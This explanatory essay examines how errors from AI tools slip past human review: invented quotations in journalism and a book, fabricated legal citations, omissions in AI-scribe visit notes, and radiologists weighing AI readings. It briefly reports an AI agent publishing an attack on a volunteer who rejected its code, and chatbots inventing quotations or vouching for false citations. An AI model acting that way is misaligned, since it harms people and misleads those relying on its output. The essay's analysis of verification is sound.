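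Vandermeersch's errors began with long reports that he didn't read in full. Joop's Dutch news item *Oud-hoofdredacteur NRC geschorst vanwege tientallen verzonnen AI-citaten* reports that he told *NRC* he had used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI mainly to summarise them. In *I am admitting my mistake*, Vandermeersch (2026) wrote that he had worked from the summaries, "trusting they were accurate". He was responsible for checking the quotations, and he probably had no editor on the newsletter who might have asked for the sources.

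One of Vandermeersch's posts was about "Journalism 2050", a special issue of the *Columbia Journalism Review*. He quoted eight commentators, academics and journalists, supposedly from the issue. Emily Bell, a Columbia professor and one of the eight, writes in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) that none of them appeared in the project, although she co-hosts its podcast. Vandermeersch could have found the problem by comparing the eight names with the table of contents.

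Menno van den Bos, a freelance journalist, searched the cited publications for the quotations and contacted *CJR*. The people quoted were also asked whether the words were theirs. Bell had supposedly said that the next frontier of journalism was "immersive understanding". She told *NRC* that she hoped she hadn't, "because it makes me sound like an idiot".

It's still unclear how the words ended up in quotation marks. The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* raises two possibilities. The tools may have invented complete quotations, or Vandermeersch may have turned their summaries of people's views into direct speech himself. His statement supports both, since he blames hallucinations but also writes that he should have presented the words as paraphrases and that some reflected his own interpretation.

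Bell rejects the paraphrase explanation because there was nothing to paraphrase. This seems right for the post about "Journalism 2050", but in other posts the writer may have put quotation marks around paraphrases himself, which breaks a basic rule of journalism. He would have discovered either mistake by opening the source.

Other editors had a chance to catch the errors too. Some of the posts also ran as articles in the *Sunday Independent* and the *Belfast Telegraph*, which have since taken them down. Joop reports that false quotations reached *NRC* as well. Vandermeersch had been the Irish editors' chief executive only months before, which probably made it harder for them to ask him for his sources.

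A few months before *NRC* published its findings, Vandermeersch realised that some quotations were wrong. He began to use AI less but didn't correct the posts, which he admits was a second mistake. He and Mediahuis agreed to suspend his fellowship temporarily.

### Summaries that became quotations

Ars Technica, an American technology site, made a similar mistake in February 2026 in an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used software library. Shambaugh had rejected code from an AI agent, which then published an attack on him. The article quoted him saying things he had never said. He noticed this himself, and the site's editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, retracted the article in a note confirming that an AI tool had generated the quotations.

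The reporter said he was ill at the time and had asked an AI tool to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog post. When it refused, he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's words, although he had access to the original post.

*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such mistakes in the trade publication Press Gazette, includes a case at The New York Times. The newspaper printed an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as a quotation from him. If such a summary is accurate, even an editor who follows Canadian politics closely may not notice the error, because the politician does hold the opinion.

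A language model can write a summary, a paraphrase and a quotation in much the same style and put quotation marks around any of them. Once a reporter has pasted the text into her notes, she can't tell them apart by looking. She can avoid the problem by using the tool only to find the right passage, then copying the words from the source herself.

People can also confuse their notes without AI. One Sheet, a newsletter from the American site Mediaite, ran invented quotations and credited genuine ones to the wrong people. Semafor asked whether AI was responsible. The newsletter's author, Colby Hall, said he made only limited use of AI and blamed a spreadsheet in which he had recorded his misinterpretation of an article as what the article said. Mediaite suspended him pending an investigation. AI's role in these errors is disputed, but Hall's explanation describes the same confusion between a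 summary and a quotation.

### A book that went through five rounds of editing

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth* came out on 12 May 2026. Five days later, a New York Times reporter asked him for the source of a quotation from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. By the next evening, Rosenbaum had acknowledged that the book contained "a handful of improperly attributed or synthetic quotes", according to The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*. The newspaper had found more than half a dozen such quotes in the sections it reviewed.

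Rosenbaum found more faulty quotations when he had the whole book checked, for a total of 26 (Rosenbaum, 2026, *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*). The notes to a podcast interview, *Steven Rosenbaum* (Harbinger, 2026), mention about 20 that AI had fabricated. The higher figure may include real quotations attributed to the wrong source, but neither account explains the difference.

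The New York Times asked the people quoted, and their answers show several kinds of error:

| Person quoted | What was wrong | What a search of the cited source would show |
|---|---|---|
| Kara Swisher, technology journalist | She never said it | The book credits her but the newspaper names no source to search |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett, psychologist | Neither of two quotations is in her book | No match |
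| Meredith Broussard, professor | The words are real, but she said them in a radio interview | No match in the cited book |
| Lee McIntyre, philosopher | The first part is real, but he didn't say the second part verbatim | A match for the first part only |

Rosenbaum used ChatGPT and Claude to organise research, summarise documents and refine his language. He says that early on he and his editors easily caught hallucinations such as dead links and quotations without a source. He also says that AI "fixed" some quotations during the 15 months of editing. If so, a quotation could have been correct when first checked and wrong by the time the book went to the printer.

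This would explain McIntyre's quotation, which is half genuine. It explains Barrett's less well, since she says that the statements are scientifically wrong and that she would never have made them. Some of the false quotations probably came from the research and others from the editing, so checking at only one stage wouldn't have caught them all.

### Why editing for style does not catch a false quotation

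Some 30 people worked on the book, which had more than 4,000 tracked changes. Editors and proofreaders questioned citations, but Rosenbaum writes that they caught the errors that "announced themselves" and missed some that "read cleanly".

An editor who reads for style looks for awkward sentences, and a language model rarely writes one, even when its facts are wrong. The model makes up quotations to suit the passage, so they often make the author's point more neatly than a real interview would. Editors are also trained not to change the words inside quotation marks, so they may read them less critically than the rest of the paragraph.

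More rounds of editing for style catch few additional false quotations. Suppose an editor who reads for style notices 5% of them. Five such editors working independently would together miss about 77% (0.95⁵), while one person who compares the quotations with their sources might miss only 5%. These percentages are hypothetical, and real editors would do worse than the calculation suggests, because a quotation that convinces one of them will probably convince the next.

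The people quoted were better at noticing what didn't sound like them. Swisher joked that ChatGPT had made her sound stiff, and Barrett objected to particular concepts. But memory isn't a reliable check either. McIntyre thought the ideas in his quotations agreed with his work and found only the words "societal value" odd, and he could say only that, to his knowledge, he had never used that phrase.

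Praise from a respected journalist doesn't show that anyone checked a book's quotations. Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her journalism, wrote the foreword to this one, and Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic* supplied a blurb. Thompson has AI compare his own book with his interview transcripts, but nobody expects a blurb writer to do that for another author.

### False citations that passed between two law firms

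Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, usually by party names, volume and page number. The first widely known case of AI-invented citations was Mata v. Avianca in 2023. A New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing decisions that didn't exist. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it had answered yes. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

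In Lacey v. State Farm, an insurance dispute in California, false citations passed through two law firms in 2025. A lawyer at Ellis George used several AI tools to write an outline for a brief. He sent it to colleagues at K&L Gates, a large international firm representing the same client, who used it in the brief. They didn't know he had used AI and didn't ask. Nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing.

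The special master, a retired judge the court had appointed to handle disputes in the case, looked up the decisions cited in the brief because its arguments interested him. According to his order, about nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the decisions didn't exist. When he asked the lawyers about those two, they filed a new version without them, but it still contained at least half a dozen AI errors. He struck the briefs, refused the request they supported, and ordered the firms to pay $31,100.

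The K&L Gates lawyers had the same problem as the editors who reprinted Vandermeersch's articles. They received finished work from an experienced colleague, and each side could assume that the other had checked it. If the outline had come with copies of the decisions, the missing ones would have been obvious. The lawyers who wrote the brief could not tell which parts of the outline came from a person's research and which from an AI tool.

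The second brief was arguably the more avoidable mistake, since by then the lawyers knew that two citations were false. One invented citation casts doubt on how the whole list was produced, so a lawyer who finds one should look up the rest. Lawyers from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, made a similar mistake in 2026. After they were caught citing fake cases, their corrected brief contained more, Masnick reports in *ai hallucinations*, a series of posts on the website Techdirt. Masnick is a fierce critic of the group, but he links to the court's document.

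### How little time a check takes

Quotations and citations are quick to verify because they are exact. If the text is digital, searching for five or six consecutive words is usually enough. Unlike the economics journalist who recognised the loaded phrase in TV2's election quiz, the person checking doesn't need to know the subject, so an intern could have caught the false citations in Lacey.

Rosenbaum's book has more than 400 citations. At three minutes each, somebody could have looked up 400 of them in 20 hours, which is little compared with 15 months of editing. Checking a random sample of 40 would have taken two hours. If the 26 bad quotations belonged to 26 different citations out of 400, the sample would have had about a 94% chance of including at least one, and finding it would have justified checking the rest.

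An editor who fully checked five randomly chosen posts from the 53 in Vandermeersch's newsletter would have had an 83% chance of finding at least one with a false quotation.

It takes much longer to show that somebody never said something. Bell spent a good while looking for where she might have made the remark about immersion, and Google's AI Overviews directed her to someone else's speech. A newsroom can avoid such searches by requiring the writer to produce the source. If the words aren't in it, the newsroom cuts the quotation, even though the person may have said them elsewhere.

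Some checks take longer, because a printed book may have no searchable text and a reporter may have to listen to an hour of a podcast to find one sentence. Finding the words also doesn't prove that the writer used them fairly. One Sheet quoted a real phrase by Brian Stelter of CNN, "internet whispers and investigative reports", but applied it to a different story from the one he was discussing. A text search would have found the phrase, but only someone who read the sentences around it would have noticed the problem.

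### Knowing about a blind spot and acting on it

Vandermeersch knew that AI tools invent quotations. He writes that he made "precisely the mistake I have repeatedly warned colleagues about". His newsletter had covered British newspapers that quoted nonexistent experts, and he had consistently called for human oversight of AI.

Rosenbaum also knew that AI tools could invent quotations. In an interview in *When AI becomes the deceiver in the room* (Lasica, 2026), published the day the book came out, he described giving ChatGPT a transcript and asking for five good quotations. It often returned some that weren't in the transcript, and apologised when he objected. So he had caught this kind of error before in his own work, when he had a transcript to check against.

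Ars Technica had reported on the risks of AI for years, and after Mata v. Avianca, lawyers had every opportunity to learn about false citations. These cases show that knowing about the risk sometimes isn't enough to prevent such errors. We can't tell from them how often it is enough, because people who know about invented quotations and therefore check every one don't end up in the news.

One reason may be that people check mainly when something looks wrong, as TV2's intern did. Vandermeersch described AI's quotations as "irresistible", and a writer is unlikely to suspect a quotation that is exactly what he hoped to hear. Rosenbaum told Ars Technica, in an interview quoted in Futurism's *Man Humiliated by His AI Use Says He Just Can't Quit*, "We look at it, it looks right." He added that they had double-checked, effectively but not completely. A rule to look up every quotation would also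 cover the ones that look right.

Mediahuis already had guidelines that, according to The Irish Times, tell journalists to verify information, make sure direct quotations are the words actually spoken, and correct mistakes promptly. These are good rules, but they describe the result journalists should achieve, and an editor can't tell from a finished article whether the writer followed them.

A fixed checking step would have to leave a record that the editor can see. For each quotation, the writer could supply a link or page number and paste in the original passage, including the sentences before and after the quotation. A second person would open a few of the sources, and the article wouldn't move forward until every passage was there. In the invented example of the school closures story, the reporter would have had no passage to paste for the mayor's quotation.

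A citation check has to be hard to skip. Law firms have long had a routine for checking citations, but in Lacey both firms left it out. The brief still reached the court because nothing in the process depended on the check. The check would have been harder to skip if the lawyer who signed the brief had refused to sign without copies of the decisions.

The writer also shouldn't let an AI tool fill in the form. The lawyer in Mata asked ChatGPT to confirm its own research, and a link from a chatbot may lead to a page that doesn't contain the quoted words. An AI tool may also change quotations while editing, so somebody should compare them with the pasted passages again after the last AI edit, which software can do in seconds.

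Rosenbaum now gives similar advice, which Harbinger summarises as treating a citation as the start of a fact check, opening every link, and confirming that the exact words are on the page. He also advises people to be wary when AI becomes especially charming. Checking citations is much more useful, because it doesn't depend on noticing the charm.

Rosenbaum still trusts AI for some quotations, however. In his article about the errors, he asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and printed its answer as a quotation credited to "ChatGPT, OpenAI". He may have copied the words perfectly, but a chatbot's answer isn't a statement by the company that makes it, so he would have had to get OpenAI's position from OpenAI.

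There is little evidence on how well a fixed step works in practice. None of these incidents allows a comparison between writers who had to supply source passages and writers who didn't, and busy people can fill in any form without checking properly. The argument for a fixed step is that in every incident whose steps are known, nobody had to open the source before the text went to the next stage.

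### Why lists of incidents give no error rate

Tobitt collects the main cases in which AI has gone wrong in journalism and asks readers to send in any she has missed. Her list, last updated in September 2026, also includes fake authors, invented experts and columnists who broke a newspaper's rules by using AI, so its length doesn't measure how common false quotations are.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a larger database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, mostly false citations. Many of these people were representing themselves. The database had passed 500 cases by November 2025 and has continued to grow. It leaves out false citations that nobody noticed or that no court mentioned in a decision.

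Both lists contain only failures that somebody discovered. The number of cases in a list depends on several things:

**listed cases = texts written with AI × share with a false quotation or citation × share of those discovered and recorded**

Suppose lawyers file 100,000 briefs written with AI in one year, 1% contain a false citation, and a database records half of those, or 500 cases. The next year, they file 400,000, 0.5% contain a false citation, and the database again records half, or 1,000 cases. The number of recorded cases has doubled although the error rate has halved. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

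The share of invented quotations and citations that is discovered probably differs a great deal between professions. In court, the other side's lawyers have a strong reason to look up every citation, and the judge may need to read the decisions. A newspaper article has no opposing side with a similar reason to check it. Van den Bos investigated a well-known former editor, and The New York Times investigated a heavily promoted book that quoted famous people who answered the Times reporter's questions. A false quotation attributed to someone obscure or dead, in a newsletter with few readers, could easily remain online for years.

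## Doctors editing visit notes drafted by AI

An editor who doubts a quotation can open the source and look for the words. A doctor who doubts a sentence in the note of a patient's visit often has only her memory of the conversation. Many doctors now get such notes from an AI scribe, a tool that listens to the visit and drafts the note for the doctor to edit and sign. O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, reviewed 57 studies of AI documentation tools and describe the usual steps:

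1. A microphone records the conversation.
2. Speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript that shows who said what.
3. A language model drafts the note from the transcript, sometimes with information from the patient's existing record.
4. The doctor reviews, edits and approves the draft.
5. The approved note goes into the patient's electronic record.

Errors can enter at the second and third steps. In one test with dictated orthodontic records, the software turned an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day into one to wear it for at least ten minutes. Speech recognition also often mishears or drops "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be a patient's whole answer to a question. The language model then selects what belongs in the note, which takes judgement even when the transcript is perfect.

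The doctor could check the draft against the transcript, but not all products keep it, and O'Kane and colleagues prefer automatic deletion where appropriate. Reading the transcript would also take over nine minutes for a 15-minute visit, since people speak about 150 words a minute and the visit would produce about 2,250 words. By comparison, clinicians in simulations spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft.

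### What 31 physicians found in their drafts

The University of California, Davis, tested an AI scribe in its clinics in July and August 2024. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report that 31 physicians used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts, or 4.7%. The physicians recorded whether each of these drafts contained any of four types of error and, if it did, rated the severity from 0 to 5, where 5 meant a potential for serious and imminent harm if nobody corrected the error.

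| Type of error | Drafts affected | Rated 1 | Rated 2–3 | Rated 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 28 | 29 | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 8 | 24 | 9 |
| Wrongly included material | 33 (9.3%) | 12 | 16 | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Material counted as wrongly included if it came up during the visit but didn't belong where the AI put it. For example, one draft recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Bias meant including or leaving out something that might lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group.

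Omissions were the most common type of error, but the physicians rated only 11% of them 4 or 5, compared with 22% of the hallucinations. One serious omission was a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had at least one error rated 4 or 5. At that rate, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have had such an error.

The rated drafts may not be typical. Taylor and colleagues asked each physician to rate 20 drafts, ten on each of two days, but most rated fewer, and the median was 11. The true error rate could be higher if doctors skipped the survey on days full of long, complicated visits, or lower if they were more likely to remember it when a draft annoyed them. Heavy users count for little in the results, because a typical physician rated about 11 drafts regardless of how many notes they produced, and one produced 809 while another produced only 10. All the physicians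 were volunteers and early adopters.

The 18% figure is the share of drafts in which the physician noticed an omission, so it also depends on memory. In the survey, physicians reported whether the draft left out anything they would have included, and nobody compared the drafts with recordings. If the scribe left out a symptom that the physician had forgotten, the draft counted as complete.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, compared notes with transcripts and found omissions in 15.4% of the notes. In summer 2026, they ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. AI models then proposed thousands of possible errors, and a panel of AI models rejected any that it could reasonably dispute. Two clinicians, one of them an author, reviewed samples of the remaining errors and agreed with 32 out of 33. At least one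 confirmed error of some kind appeared in 31.3% of the notes.

That percentage depends on what counts as an error. For a fifth of the notes, the researchers also gave the panel instructions that were more lenient about what counted as an error, and it confirmed 79.0% of the possible errors instead of 9.3%. The share of those notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. If a hospital compares two scribes by their published error rates, the difference may therefore reflect how errors were defined rather than how accurate the scribes are.

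Doctors leave things out of their own notes too. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which AI was less likely than clinicians to omit information but more likely to add irrelevant or invented details. But The Hospitalist reports on a comparison in which AI scribes scored lower than people in every category, including thoroughness. So it isn't clear that a doctor who stops using an AI scribe will omit less from her notes.

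### What doctors change in the drafts

At the University of California, Irvine, researchers compared drafts with the notes that clinicians finally signed. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, analysed 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians, written between September 2024 and August 2025 with two commercial scribes. They found 713 edits, each covering one or more neighbouring sentences:

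| What the edit concerned | Number of edits | Share of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Orders, such as tests and procedures | 285 | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 216 | 30.3% |
| Prescriptions and other medication details | 195 | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 185 | 25.9% |

One edit could concern several of these. The percentages are shares of edits, so they don't mean that doctors changed the orders in 40% of visits. The sample included only edited notes, so it can't show how often doctors sign a draft unchanged.

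Some edits made a vague or wrong detail usable. One draft gave the dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed this to 500 mg. Other edits made a claim more cautious, such as by changing "due to" to "likely due to". Nobody checked the drafts or the edits for accuracy. Nearly a third of the changes to individual words were insertions. Some of these may have restored things the AI scribe had left out, and others may have added things that nobody said during the visit.

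The amount of editing is a poor measure of how carefully doctors check. At Davis, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited, according to the scribe vendor's figures for 960 notes. Many of the unedited notes may have needed no changes, since physicians rated 68% of the drafts in their sample as having no problems. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians, and taste probably explains much of that difference.

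*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews at Irvine with 30 clinicians, held in January and February 2026, about how they edited drafts from an AI scribe called Abridge. Only 17 mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record, while 26 wanted the note to look more professional or be quicker to read, 25 wanted details that their specialty requires, and 25 had billing or legal reasons. One clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", in case the patient turned out to have it. A doctor could therefore edit a note heavily and still miss an error such as a wrong dose.

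### Trusting the scribe with part of a note

Abridge, an AI scribe, drafts up to four sections of a visit note, and clinicians can choose which ones to insert. The history describes the problem as the patient tells it. The physical exam and results sections cover what the doctor and the tests found. The assessment and plan gives the doctor's view of what is wrong and what should happen next. Guo and colleagues found that clinicians often either edited the drafts heavily or used the scribe only for sections they considered reliable.

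These sections varied by specialty, but the complaints suggest that the history is usually a safer choice than the assessment and plan. The history mostly retells what people said, which a microphone can pick up. The assessment depends on reasoning that the doctor may never say aloud, such as why she ruled out another diagnosis. In earlier research by the same team, clinicians edited the assessment and plan most heavily. One interviewee in psychiatry called these drafts "severely lacking". Others said that the scribe turned passing remarks into separate diagnoses or recorded a "possibly" as a certainty.

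Many clinicians used the assessment drafts anyway. AI drafted the history in 149 of the 200 notes in the Irvine sample and the assessment and plan in 135, but the physical exam in only 18 and the results in only 12. Perhaps a poor draft of the assessment still saves some typing.

An AI scribe may be reliable at drafting histories for a doctor who finds few errors in them, but she still has to check for the occasional error. Interviewees reported that scribes had recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's, or kept the first version of a story after the patient had corrected it. Confusing the patient with a companion is less of a concern for a specialist who sees most patients alone than for a paediatrician, who always has a parent in the room.

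A doctor who trusts one section of the draft can also carry its errors into another. If she reads the drafted history before writing her own assessment, she may base the assessment on a history that lacks a symptom. She could avoid this by writing the assessment first, from memory, and then checking whether the history contains everything she used.

A section of a note can also look routine and be completely wrong. Two of the three AI scribes tested by Fox and colleagues wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one of these calls, the doctor said that they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, yet the note still included a physical exam section describing the rash. A doctor who skimmed that section because it usually contains standard phrases would have signed a note recording an examination that never took place.

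### How a missing symptom goes unnoticed

Suppose a 58-year-old man sees his doctor about a painful shoulder. As he takes his shirt off for the examination, he mentions that his trousers have become loose, although he hasn't changed his diet. The doctor asks a question about it and returns to the shoulder. The scribe produces this draft:

> Three weeks of right shoulder pain, worse when reaching overhead. No injury, numbness or weakness. Examination: pain when raising the arm above shoulder height, full strength. Assessment: probable rotator cuff tendinopathy. Plan: physiotherapy, ibuprofen as needed, review in six weeks.

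The draft note leaves out a remark about weight loss. Every sentence in the note is correct, every section is filled in, and the plan follows from the assessment. The note reads better without the weight loss, which would have been the only sentence that didn't fit. The doctor can notice the omission only if she remembers the remark, and she has spent most of the visit thinking about a shoulder.

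An omission from a visit note may cause harm later. A colleague who sees the patient six weeks later and finds no mention of his weight can't tell whether he said it was stable, whether nobody asked, or whether the scribe left out his answer. In a similar real case from the Davis pilot, a draft left out a patient's discussion of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. The physician rated the omission 4 out of 5.

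Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that people and AI tools copy, summarise and code notes after the doctor has signed them, so a small error can grow as it moves through the record. They argue that hospitals should measure safety at that stage as well as in the first draft. A later summary of the shoulder note could be accurate and still omit the weight loss, because the note itself omits it.

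Doctors can make this kind of omission easier to see by recording what patients deny as well as what they report. Several clinicians at Irvine said they added such negative findings because the scribe had missed them. If a practice's notes always have a line for weight, the doctor can distinguish "no change" from a missing answer, and an empty line is a prompt to think back to the visit. This works only for questions in the template. It would not help with an omitted remark about something else, such as a neighbour who had started doing the patient's shopping.

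### Editing at once and editing hours later

A doctor who edits the shoulder note as soon as the man leaves may still remember his remark about the trousers. If she edits it in the evening, after 20 patients, she may have forgotten the remark or be unsure who made it. The draft could also make her more likely to forget, because she can easily mistake a smooth account of the visit for her own memory.

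Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and 18% of her drafts have a noticeable omission, as at Davis. That is an average of 3.6 drafts a day. If she catches 80% of these omissions by editing right after each visit, about 0.7 a day will remain, compared with 1.8 if she edits in the evening and catches 50%. These two catch rates are invented, and direct evidence on the effect of delay is hard to find.

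In the Davis pilot, physicians began rating a draft a median of 3.9 hours after the recording ended, and a quarter of the ratings started more than 21 hours afterwards. Taylor and colleagues say the delay may have caused bias, although they think same-day ratings limited the problem. They don't report whether physicians who waited longer found fewer omissions. That comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because physicians who rate their notes late may be busier. A fair test would randomly assign visits to immediate or evening editing, then compare the signed notes with the recordings.

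Delay in checking the note probably matters less for errors that the doctor can check against a record. She can compare a drug dose with the prescription the next morning as easily as right after the visit. But she may have only her memory to check a patient's passing remark against, especially if the product has deleted the recording.

Editing each draft right after the visit has a drawback too, because a doctor with a full waiting room may only glance at it. At 4.5 minutes per draft, 20 drafts take an hour and a half. If she can't edit properly between patients, she could write down a few words about the visit ("shoulder, loose trousers") before she opens the draft, then compare them with it in the evening. Some clinicians at Irvine summarise the visit aloud before the patient leaves. This repeats each point in case the AI scribe missed it the first time, and it may prompt the patient to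 mention something the doctor has forgotten.

### What the microphone cannot pick up

AI drafts are certain to leave out some information because nobody says it aloud, as when a patient points to a spot on his arm or a doctor feels a lump and says nothing. Clinicians at Irvine have learned to describe such things for the microphone. One says things like "It looks like there's a rash on your right arm", and another names each step of an examination while doing it. But patients may not understand the medical terms that make for a good note, and may not want to hear every finding as soon as the doctor makes it.

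A camera can record some of what people don't say. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) had ten pharmacists wear Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which have a built-in camera, in simulated interviews about a patient's medicines. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then filled in a structured record from the recordings. The researchers tested it on 100 interviews with 2,160 pieces of information, once with video and once with only sound.

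| | Sound only | Video and sound |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,750 (81%) | 2,114 (98%) |
| Omissions | 358 | 10 |
| False statements | 52 | 36 |
| Strength and form of the medicine correct | 28% | 97% |

Most of the improvement came from details printed on the packages, such as a tablet's strength, which people had no reason to read out. The camera almost eliminated omissions, but the difference in false statements was not statistically significant. Omissions made up 87% of the errors with sound only, whereas 78% of the errors with video were false statements, so a pharmacist who switched to the glasses would have to check for different things. For example, the AI recorded a 145 mg tablet as 160 mg, and recorded no known allergies for a patient who was allergic to prawns.

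The study's conditions favoured video. The medicine packages were always present, the labels were new, and the light was good. The researchers had also refined their instructions to the AI using video, and they acknowledge that it might have done better on sound alone with instructions written for audio. Each piece of information also had its own field, where the AI could mark it as missing, a warning that doctors don't get when they read an ordinary note.

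Sometimes information is missing from the draft because an interpreter left it out, so the doctor never learned it either. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports a test of two scribes on simulated visits with 20 interpreter errors, nine of them omissions. Six of those omissions carried over into one scribe's notes and seven into the other's. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language couldn't catch them from memory, however soon she edited the draft.

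### Errors that researchers planted on purpose

The Davis physicians reported errors in drafts, but nobody examined the notes they then signed, so the pilot doesn't show what share of the errors they caught. In 2025, Biro and colleagues measured how often physicians caught errors planted in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, which are simpler than visit notes. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 messages with draft replies in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians had removed the errors before sending the replies.

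The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to Fox, Markham and colleagues' summary of the experiment in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). On average, about three of the four errors would have reached patients. The physicians caught omissions and objective errors at similar rates, which is surprising if omissions are especially hard to notice, as O'Kane and colleagues think they may be. But with 20 physicians and four flawed drafts, the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference. It does suggest that doctors miss many errors that are visible on the page, as well as omissions.

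The catch rate for visit notes could well be different. A doctor editing a note has usually just spoken to the patient, whereas the physicians in the simulation had no conversation to remember. But doctors in ordinary practice don't think their edits are being studied, so they may read less carefully.

Catch rates can vary widely. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, which are easier to spot than a language model's fluent errors.

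Researchers at NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, tested AI-drafted summaries of hospital stays on 100 admissions. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that residents, who are doctors still in training, edited the AI's summaries less than those written by physicians, though senior doctors later found more inaccuracies in the AI's summaries. The residents may have trusted the polished text too much, which is called automation bias. Senior doctors gave these summaries a second check, but only one person reads most visit notes before they go into the record.

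### Asking a second AI to look for omissions

Hospitals could have another language model compare each draft with the transcript before the doctor sees it. In their second paper, Fox and colleagues tested how well this works. They made flawed copies of correct notes, each with one fact removed, added or altered. They had a model judge the notes in eight ways and measured how often it scored a flawed note below the correct version. By guessing, it would do so half the time.

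The scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions, where the worst version did no better than chance. The researchers attribute this gap to the fact that an omission, unlike a false sentence, leaves no words for the model to flag. Changing the wording of the instructions or asking the model eight times helped very little.

The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. People do the same when they write down the essential facts before reading a summary. One version of the method caught 24.6% of the notes that had an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct ones. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both failed when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note, for instance when a finding was missing from the examination section but still mentioned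 in the diagnosis.

If a clinic applied the more cautious version to 100 drafts, 18 of which had an omission, it would correctly flag about four drafts and wrongly flag about two. About 14 of the 94 unflagged drafts would still have an omission, so a doctor reading one of them would face a 15% chance of an omission, compared with 18% without the tool. The real figures could be worse, because the researchers found that the settings from their test didn't carry over to notes from commercial scribes.

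The flags could do harm if the doctor checks less carefully when she doesn't see one. If she used to catch half of the 18 omissions on her own, nine remained in her signed notes. With the tool, she corrects the four or so that it flags, but she must still find at least a third of the others herself, or her signed notes will have more omissions than before the clinic introduced the tool.

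## Radiologists and endoscopists working with AI readings

A radiologist who doubts an AI tool's reading still has the scan on her screen, whereas a doctor editing a drafted visit note works from memory. She can also form her own opinion before she looks at the tool's. Most of these tools mark suspicious spots on an image or put the image in a category, so fluent wording is less of a problem than with language models, but they usually give no reasons for their results.

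Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, describe how three departments of a large American teaching hospital worked with AI tools. They observed 40 radiologists for more than 500 hours over ten months, starting in January 2019. The tools are old by now. Unlike most chatbots, though, an approved medical AI system in the United States can't change until regulators approve an update, so what a radiologist learns about its errors stays true for a while.

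### What three departments did when the tool disagreed

In all three departments, the radiologists formed their own view first and then looked at the tool's result. The two differed in most cases.

| Department | What the tool showed | What the radiologist could compare it with | Usual response to a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest (lung cancer) | Circles around possible nodules | A CT scan in thin slices, earlier scans | Examined each mark and often revised the diagnosis |
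| Breast (breast cancer) | Shapes on areas it classified as malignant | Mammograms from two angles, earlier images, medical history | Glanced at the marks and dismissed most of them |
| Children's (bone age) | An age in years and months | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook of standard images | Looked at the same images again and rarely changed the estimate |

The chest radiologists worried most about missing a nodule, a small growth that may be cancer. A CT scan can show hundreds of small white circles that are normal tissue or bone, so the tool helped by pointing to places they might have overlooked. One radiologist finished his reading and then found that the tool had marked three spots he hadn't flagged. After examining them, he rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis.

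The breast radiologists saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. Judging whether an abnormal area was malignant was harder for them than finding it, and the tool's unexplained marks did little to help them decide. The tool also kept marking scars and harmless calcium deposits. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one of them said. When the tool failed to mark an area that worried them, they didn't think they could cancel a biopsy for that reason. So disagreements with the tool rarely changed their decisions.

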